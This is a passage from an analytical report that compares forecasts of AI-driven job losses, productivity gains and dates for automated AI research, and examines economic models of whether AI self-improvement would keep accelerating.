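Successive editions of the survey have given very different totals. The 2023 edition projected a net loss of 14 million jobs by 2027, with 69 million created and 83 million eliminated, according to CNN's *14 million jobs worldwide will vanish in the next 5 years* (2023). The 2025 edition projected a net gain of 78 million by 2030. In 2023 employers were worried about inflation and slow growth, and those worries may have affected their hiring plans more than anything they knew about 2027. They also expected less automation than they had in 2020, when they predicted that machines would do 47%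 of business tasks by 2025. In 2023 they predicted 42% by 2027.

The WEF's forecast of AI displacement can be compared with JPMorgan's because both are global and cover about five years. The WEF forecasts 18 million jobs displaced across all the occupations it surveys, while JPMorgan's scenario has 24 million displaced among knowledge workers alone. The WEF also counts 19 million jobs created by AI, but JPMorgan's scenario doesn't include job creation. Comparing the WEF's net figure with JPMorgan's gross one makes the two forecasts seem much further apart than they are.

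### Expert panels

Panels of AI researchers and forecasters usually predict when AI will reach a capability, and turning that date into a number of jobs requires further assumptions. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences about when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist. The term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the results published in 2026, the median date is 2042.

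The Forecasting Research Institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for AGI's arrival is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

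High-level machine intelligence includes physical work, such as plumbing, and has to be cheaper than people, which should make it arrive later than AGI. But the institute's definition of AGI requires AI to beat very good professionals, which should delay AGI. Because the definitions differ, the eight years between 2042 and 2050 don't measure how much more optimistic one group is than the other.

Wording can matter far more than this. In some of its earlier surveys, AI Impacts asked some researchers, chosen at random, when machines would be able to do every task, and asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023. The median was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. The 2016 survey had a similar gap, with medians of 2061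 and 2138.

The two events should happen at about the same time, since a machine that can do every task more cheaply than people can presumably do every job made up of those tasks. The order of the questions may explain the 69-year gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers had to consider particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and think of a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Someone with a difficult job in mind may give a much later date than someone thinking of tasks in the abstract. Whatever the reason, the gap suggests that many of these researchers did not have a settled view of when machines could do all human work.

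The 2042 date is the researchers' answer to the question about tasks. Anyone who uses it to forecast employment should include their answer about occupations, or at least treat 2042 as the early end of the range they might give. AI Impacts also told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt. Even a correct date therefore wouldn't show how quickly adoption will happen, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of that.

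### The share of work that AI takes over

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ even more than the forecasts of job losses, and the reason is unusually easy to find. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI takes over by the average saving on that work:

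1. About 20% of work is exposed to AI.
2. Firms can profitably automate about 23% of the exposed work within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all work.
3. AI cuts the total cost of that work by about 14%.
4. 4.6% × 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole ten years.

Goldman's 15% is more than 20 times Acemoglu's figure, although the two forecasts use slightly different measures of productivity. Acemoglu's formula would give a 15% gain if AI cut costs by 30% on half of the economy's work. His figure for profitable automation came from a study of computer vision, and his figure for cost savings came from early experiments with language models. Someone who thinks AI agents have made these inputs obsolete can replace them, but would have to change more than one to reach 15%. Raising the exposed share from 20% to 100%, for instance, gives a gain of only 3.3%.

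J.P. Morgan Wealth Management expects that the US economy "could see a 50% boost in productivity" over the next 10 to 15 years. If this refers to the level of productivity, the gain is more than three times Goldman's. But it could also mean that productivity grows by 3% a year instead of 2%, which would add only about 10–16% after 10 to 15 years, close to Goldman's figure.

Economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh use the same kind of task model as Acemoglu in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) to examine what happens if AI and robots can eventually do everything. As long as only people can do some necessary tasks, those tasks limit total output, and the people who do them can earn high wages. Once machines can do all the tasks, firms can expand production by building more machines, without more workers. Growth can then speed up greatly, while wages fall towards the cost of having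 a machine do the same work.

The two sides assume that AI will take over different shares of tasks. Acemoglu assumes under 5% within ten years, while Korinek and Suh assume all of them eventually. Both could be right, because full automation could still come after the ten years from 2024 that Acemoglu covers. Neither paper shows that its assumed share is correct, so a reader who has to choose between them needs evidence about how many tasks AI can complete without a person and how fast that number is growing.

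## Find out how a date for automated AI research was reached

Forecasters usually predict when AI research will be automated by extending a trend until it reaches a level they consider high enough. They can measure the trend, but they have to choose the level and decide what event it represents. Published dates range from 2027 into the 2030s, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

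### What event each date refers to

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts. It is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI that a company would rather keep using for software engineering than keep all its human software engineers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", the project's version of an automated AI researcher. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Both definitions depend on what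 a company would prefer, so it could reach either milestone and keep all its staff, and outsiders might not notice.

The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. For the forecast to come true, a company has to actually do this. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, and his probability rises evenly through 2028, his median falls around the end of August 2028.

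Clark also contributed to the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They write that "some tentative extrapolations" of recent trends suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Such an AI might still need people to choose the projects, so this milestone could come well before an automated AI researcher.

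Forecasts also differ in the conditions they assume. Until August 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project had not settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. The project then decided to assume in its forecasts that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible.

The table includes OpenAI's target and a forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from anyone who signs up. The people named in the third column, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, are the project's forecasters.

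| Source and date of issue | Event | Date and probability | Condition | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Unclear | Trend in time horizon |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (Halstead) | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | Trends in time horizon, uplift and revenue, adjusted by judgement |
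| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | "Likely" in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Several trends and a simulation, after new evidence from METR |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028, no probability | None stated | Company target |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated | Personal judgement |
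| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI automates months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028, no probability | Recent trends continue | Extrapolation |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First "general AI system" | Median October 2032 | None | Pooled forecasts of about 1,900 people |

### OpenAI's date is a target

The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards building, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance work on deep learning and alignment. Sam Altman made the goal public in October 2025 and added, "We may totally fail at this goal". A company might sensibly set a target it has only a 30% chance of meeting, because success would be worth so much and a deadline helps direct money and staff.

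March 2028 is therefore OpenAI's target, not its median forecast. The target shows that the company thinks the date is possible and is working to meet it, which makes early automation somewhat more likely. But OpenAI decides what counts as an automated researcher, so it could announce success with a system that Clark or the AI Futures Project would not accept.

Anthropic, by contrast, has made a forecast. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, no other AI company appears to have an official one. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, which would match or exceed the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood's writer is sceptical. If the systems don't appear by then, Anthropic's forecast will have been wrong, whereas OpenAI could miss its target without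 having misjudged its chances of meeting it.

### From time horizons to a date

The AI Futures Project's April forecast began with *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR publishes the measurements. Turning them into a date takes four steps:

1. Fit the trend. Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5 months. The earlier estimate was 5.5 months, but METR's revised measurements showed a faster trend and newer models kept up with it.
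2. Choose the horizon that counts as sufficient. Kokotajlo requires an AI to complete tasks that take a person one year, with 80% success. He had required three years until Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.
3. Allow for the gap between benchmarks and real work. METR's tasks come with clear goals, while engineers at an AI company often have to work out what colleagues want and avoid breaking code that others depend on. One way to allow for this is to require a much longer horizon than most coding jobs seem to need.
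4. Add the effect of AI on its own research. The model translates the required horizon into *effective compute*, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. It then simulates how much faster effective compute grows as AI does more of the research.

The fourth step can change the date by years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. A significant reason was that the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

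In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project listed the causes without dividing the shift among them, but a simplified calculation gives a rough idea of how much each contributed. If AI had an 80% time horizon of one hour in February 2026, and a year is 2,000 working hours, the horizon must double about 11 times to reach one year and 12.5 times to reach three. The last column of the table assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as a crude substitute for the simulation.

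| Required horizon | First doubling takes | Date if doubling time stays constant | Date if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | November 2031 | June 2029 |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | February 2031 | April 2029 |
| 3 years | 4 months | April 2030 | July 2028 |
| 1 year | 4 months | October 2029 | May 2028 |

Cutting the required horizon from three years to one brings the date forward by six to nine months if the doubling time is constant. If each doubling is quicker than the last, the change is only two or three months, because the final doublings are short. The shorter initial doubling time brings the date forward by 10 to 19 months. On these figures, the new doubling time explains more of Kokotajlo's shift than his change of mind about the horizon does.

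The choice between the last two columns matters most and is the hardest to settle from data. In the AI Futures model, a single parameter determines whether doublings get easier. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this parameter alone could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33. METR acknowledges that a complex model can be more accurate, but it is also harder to understand and more sensitive to its assumptions.

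### Adding uplift and revenue

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore added two more trends and put the most weight on the uplift that AI gives software engineers at AI companies.

An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this number keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The calculation is short:

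1. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19.
2. That takes about 4.2 doublings, since 2 to the power of 4.2 is roughly 19.
3. At five months each, the doublings take 21 months and end in May 2028.

The date depends heavily on the first number, present uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound. If uplift is 1.04, AI needs nearly nine doublings and the date becomes spring 2030. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027.

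The revenue method uses the leading AI company's annualised revenue, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first has an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

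All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same forecasters chose the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland, however, saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift values. The agreement would be much stronger evidence if a separate team had chosen the inputs for each method.

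The published forecasts also include adjustments based on the forecasters' judgment. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland usually adds time for mistakes that he can't identify in advance. The older model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, but he chose a median of 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

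### The move to 2027

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues said they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been below 4% in even their most aggressive model-based forecast.

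They then tried several ways of getting from the new estimate to a date:

- They kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date among these was February 2027.
- They extended the recent improvement in AI's *research taste*, its skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. This gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty about the inputs.
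- They extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does with little supervision, which gave late 2027.
- They extended the uplift that staff reported, which gave mid-2028.

The earliest date deserves the least trust. It comes from simulated futures that the forecasters had considered very unlikely. In those futures, the numbers that set the speed of later progress also tend to be extreme. If METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, this method selects the wrong futures. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, they got a later date.

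Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports the AI Futures Project's view that a public chart supports the near-doubling in benchmark progress, but that the 80% guess and the 1.7 built on it have much less public support. The forecasters published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

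Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved roughly three years earlier, to 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi quotes his previous median as about 2030. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of arrival before 2029. April's mid-2028 forecast was for an automated coder, so comparing it with 2027 makes the change look like about a year. The summary attached to the article from 凤凰网 gives the change as five months, but the article itself explains that this is how far the acceleration due to AI is ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

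Someone can accept METR's findings and still disagree with the new date. The blogger thezvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### What researchers and superforecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were in universities, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research and how that might unfold, what companies would do with such systems, and which risks and rules mattered most.

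Seventeen of the 25 researchers described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about how long this would take and what would follow. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

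These proportions don't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom only 25 (14%) took part. They found ten of the 25 through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. People who already take the subject seriously were probably more likely to accept. The interviewers also defined automated research broadly, to include any AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. A researcher could expect such an AI soon and still think an AI that replaces researchers is decades away.

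Outsiders' dates might be too late if companies keep their most capable AI private, because a forecaster who fits a trend only to released models would miss the most recent progress. Of the 20 participants in the study who clearly addressed whether AI capable of research would be released, half expected companies to keep it for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. (The abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such systems to themselves.) The Indian Express reports that the models behind the acceleration at Anthropic were unreleased.

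In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about the speed of progress instead of the arrival of a particular system. AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that AI would compress six years of progress into two, which means progress three times as fast for two years. Even if METR's November estimate is right, a doubling of speed at one company falls well short of that. But both groups answered before the November evidence, and someone who believes the speed has already doubled should probably give a higher probability than they did.

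### Why the Metaculus date moved later

In December 2024 the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system was 2031, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025) by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. By July 2026 the median had moved later, to October 2032. The AI Futures forecasters moved their dates earlier over the first eight months of 2026, and again in November.

The two forecasts cover different events. To count on Metaculus, a single system has to be publicly announced by its developers and pass several tests, including passing for human in a two-hour conversation and directing a robot to assemble a complicated model car. A company could automate all of its AI research with a secret model that has never controlled a robot. If coding AI improves quickly but robots improve less than expected, the date for automated research should move earlier and the Metaculus date later.

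Metaculus forecasters also have to allow for pauses, new laws and wars, while the AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 45% (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%). Then AI advances faster than expected, which raises the chance without a slowdown to 70% but alarms governments enough to make a slowdown 60% likely. The overall chance falls to 34% (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%). This person could consistently move their date earlier for the AI Futures Project and later for Metaculus.

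Part of the contrast comes from the choice of starting point. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked median dates for a "superhuman coder" and found that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in the first quarter of 2026. So both their dates and Metaculus's moved later for part of the period. The Metaculus forecast from July 2026 predates METR's report by more than three months, so we can't tell from it whether Metaculus forecasters found the new evidence from Anthropic less convincing than the AI Futures Project did.

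## Test whether automated research would keep speeding up

Knowing when AI research will be automated isn't enough to predict how fast AI will improve afterwards. Progress keeps speeding up only if AI gets better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find. Most forecasts of self-improvement compare these effects using a model that economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth.

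### The feedback equation

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much an AI company can get out of a given amount of computing power, and let R be the research effort. The model is:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and a is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to more effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries only 41% faster, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 1 and effort stays constant, software improves by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

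While people do the research, R grows only when companies hire. Once AI does all of it, R grows with S, because software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With each doubling of S, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ exceeds β, that is, if r = λ/β, the "returns to research effort" from the first section, is above 1.

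The table sets β to 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Change in time per doubling | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| 1 | None | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.9 | 46% shorter | 1.3 days | 2.2 years |

Progress can be substantial even if it slows down. At r = 0.7, automated research completes ten doublings in 30 years, which makes software about 1,000 times better. A fixed number of human researchers would need about 1,000 years to do the same with the same β. At the other extreme, a doubling every 1.3 days is a sign that something is missing from the equation, since researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

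Chan and colleagues used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they found that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. Software would then be over 350 times as efficient. If r were 1.1 and β were 1, the same speed-up would take five years and require a ten-billion-fold improvement in efficiency. Software efficiency has physical limits, so an r barely above 1 might never lead to an intelligence explosion.

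### How researchers estimated r

Nobody has observed AI doing all of its own research, so estimates of r come from years when people did the research. If software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, r is 1 if software efficiency doubles as research effort doubles, and 2 if efficiency quadruples.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI tried two measures of effort in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They first counted published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. This gave the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite. Language models were the only field where the whole 90% interval, from 1.07 to 3.21, was above 1.

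Ho and Whitfill's other measure of effort combined OpenAI's staff with its computing power from 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold, and software efficiency tripled. Weighting computing power at two-thirds of the total, as they did, gives an r of about 0.96. Changing the measure of effort therefore changes the result from progress that speeds up to progress that just about fades.

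Both measures miss some of the effort. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, and OpenAI's staff learn from academic research. Ho and Whitfill think that academic effort has grown more slowly than effort inside AI companies, so including it would raise r. But Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and that some improvements credited to better software may have worked only because the training runs were so large. With computing power held fixed, r would be lower.

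The model may also fail when research effort grows very quickly. Economists have tested it on economies where research effort grows by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply that effort many times over in a short period. The model also treats smarter AI as equivalent to more AI. A million mediocre researchers might never match one brilliant one, in which case smarter AI would add more to research than the model predicts.

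Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, wrote much of the work arguing that a software-driven explosion is plausible. But their papers rely on the same small amount of data about r, so they aren't separate confirmations that r is above 1. Davidson and Thomas Houlden acknowledge in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) that their paper and an earlier one by Daniel Eth and Davidson both "draw heavily" on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. The paper by Chan and colleagues, which Davidson and Eth helped write, takes its values of r from Epoch AI.

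### Experiments need computing power

The main objection to a software-driven explosion is that research requires experiments as well as ideas. Suppose a team of ten has enough chips for 20 experiments a month. Ninety more researchers would help the team choose better experiments and learn more from each, but it could still run only 20 a month. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model.

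How much limited computing power would slow automated research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if a firm can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other, and complements if it needs both. They often describe this relationship with a number, ρ (rho). If ρ is below zero, computing power caps the speed of research, however many researchers there are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that at ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

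The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. If labour and computing power count equally, it is about 1,000 at ρ = −0.1, 32 at −0.2, 4 at −0.5 and 2 at −1. Forethought quotes Epoch AI as saying it knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other. A ceiling of 2 would rule out an intelligence explosion, but a ceiling of 30 hardly would, since a year's progress would take 12 days at that speed.

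At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling, but extra researchers add less and less. Ho and Whitfill worked through this case assuming that computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output. Doubling the effective effort then takes eight times as many researchers, and all their estimates of r fall by a factor of three, from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 to a range of 0.4 to 0.63, so progress fades.

One reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they design them more carefully and drop unpromising ideas sooner. Another is that with more efficient software, each experiment needs less computing power. If each doubling of S also doubles the number of experiments that the same chips can run, both inputs grow and the threefold cut no longer applies.

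This second reply works only if small experiments are informative. A company might be able to trust a result only after testing it at close to the size of its largest model, and have enough chips for ten such tests. More efficient software would let it test more capable models, but it could still run only ten tests. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu which suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs. It isn't known whether they have to. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but some methods, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help large models far more than small ones. Chan and colleagues therefore call the evidence on computing power mixed.

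### Whether today's feedback is strong enough

The estimates of r concern a future in which AI does all the research. Tom Cunningham and eight other economists ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether the partial automation of 2026 is already enough. They count several feedback loops:

- Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder.
- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The economists call this the core feedback loop.
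- More capable AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data.
- More efficient ways of running AI let a company put more AI researchers to work on the same chips.

Each link in a feedback loop can be measured by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. For example, if 1% better algorithms make AI 2% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up discovery by 0.3%, the core loop has a strength of 0.6. If past discoveries contribute another 0.3, the total is 0.9 and growth fades. The total would have to exceed 1 for progress to keep speeding up without more staff or chips.

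The economists' calculation leaves out the loops that run through revenue, partly because these are slower. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure capability:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more effort yields about 15% more efficiency.
2. One more point on the ECI takes about 15% more efficiency.
3. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least 15%.
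4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since reported an uplift of 4. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% a point.

The economists therefore conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though they appear to be strengthening. An uplift of about 9 over the same 16 points would have met the threshold.

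The 9% could be too high. The economists think that staff overstated their uplift, and making people more productive raises total research effort by a smaller percentage, because research also depends on computing power. But the 9% is an average over 16 points, so the recent rate could be higher. If uplift had reached only 1.5 after the first ten points and then risen to 4, the last six points would have added about 18% each, above the threshold.

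The threshold is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists other estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and using them in the same formula changes the result. The last row shows an illustrative case in which research effort grows faster, as may have happened recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

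| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

With the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, the threshold falls below 9% and the conclusion reverses, so it is better to treat "not currently strong enough" as a best guess from rough inputs than as a measurement.

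The economists also suggest a way to estimate the gain per ECI point without asking anyone about uplift. Under certain assumptions, the gain equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, times a multiplier they estimate at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, a 15% gain would require AI researchers to account for about half of research spending. No company publishes that share, but the economists think it is still low. This supports their conclusion, although the studies behind the multiplier are old.

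A loop can also pass the threshold and then weaken. AI may be good at improving only some parts of a system, and the others would eventually hold back the whole system. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, even a perfect version could only double its speed. METR tested AI agents on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents made cheap gains early but more or less stopped finding improvements after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding them for longer.

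AI might improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code faster, but slowly at most paid work. Self-improvement requires only the skills that help AI research. Forecasting mass job losses from self-improvement therefore requires a separate argument that progress will spread to other work.

### Why fast progress doesn't prove self-amplification

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the threshold in the way epidemiologists describe an infection. A disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev's "reproduction number" shows whether each gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger gain in the next generation of models:

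R_AI = χ · a / σ

Here a is how much research productivity rises as AI improves, not the constant in the earlier equation. χ (chi) is the fraction of this gain that survives review, testing and training to reach the next model, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then aχ/σ is 0.75 and gains shrink from one model to the next. If a company reviewed AI's work more efficiently and χ rose to 0.8, the result would be 1.2, even with the same AI.

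Hiring more people or buying more chips can speed up progress without changing this number. A company could therefore advance very fast while still below the threshold, or cross it without anyone noticing at first. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed can't by itself show which side of the threshold the company is on.

The time between model generations limits the speed even above the threshold. If each generation multiplies a gain by 1.5 and improvements take six months to reach the next model, the gain can grow by at most half every six months, however many researchers work on it. Training runs at leading companies can take three months or more, although the companies can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

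Several companies can cross the threshold together even if none has crossed it alone. For example, if two companies each have a number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's published ideas, shared tools and former staff, their combined number is 1.1. Measurements taken inside only one company would miss this combined effect.

Burtsev also simulated several futures as illustrations, not forecasts. Without feedback, he set human-level AI 24 years away, in line with expert surveys, and superintelligence 96 years away. Feedback too weak to cross the threshold still brought superintelligence 22 years closer. In his most extreme case, both arrived within five years and less than six months apart. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, so he chose values that would produce a range of outcomes, and the dates don't show which future is likely.

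The threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is closely related to Burtsev's, and both apply to the system as it is now, whereas the condition that r exceeds 1 applies to research that AI has fully automated. Someone can therefore consistently believe that r is 1.5 and that today's loop is too weak to reach the threshold, because people still do much of the work. Chan and colleagues hold roughly this view, writing that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite the nine economists for this, so their agreement adds little evidence.

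### Measurements that would settle the question

AI companies could collect most of the missing data. The table combines proposals from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and from Ho and Whitfill.

| Measurement | Favours continued acceleration | Favours fading |
|---|---|---|
| Output of research teams that get newer or older models at random | Each ECI point adds well over 15% | Each point adds much less |
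| Progress of teams that get large or small computing budgets at random | Teams with small budgets find nearly as much | Discoveries fall in line with the budget |
| Whether methods found in small training runs work in large ones | They usually do | They often fail |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency since 2024, compared with growth in research effort | Efficiency grows faster | Effort grows faster |
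| How much software progress comes from better data | Little, or AI can produce the data itself | Most, and the data has to come from people |

Randomised trials with leading models would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, the economists suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled. If doubling both would double progress but doubling staff alone would add only 5%, computing power is a severe bottleneck. Managers could be wrong, but they make these trade-offs whenever they set a budget.

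Companies would also need to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures, because voluntary reports are incomplete and vary between companies.

### What a forecast assumes if it leaves out r or computing power

Many forecasts never mention r, but a reader can often work out what they assume about it:

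- A forecast that extends a trend at a constant pace assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue. The computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and staff at leading AI companies have doubled or tripled each year. If this growth slows, AI's own contribution has to make up the difference.
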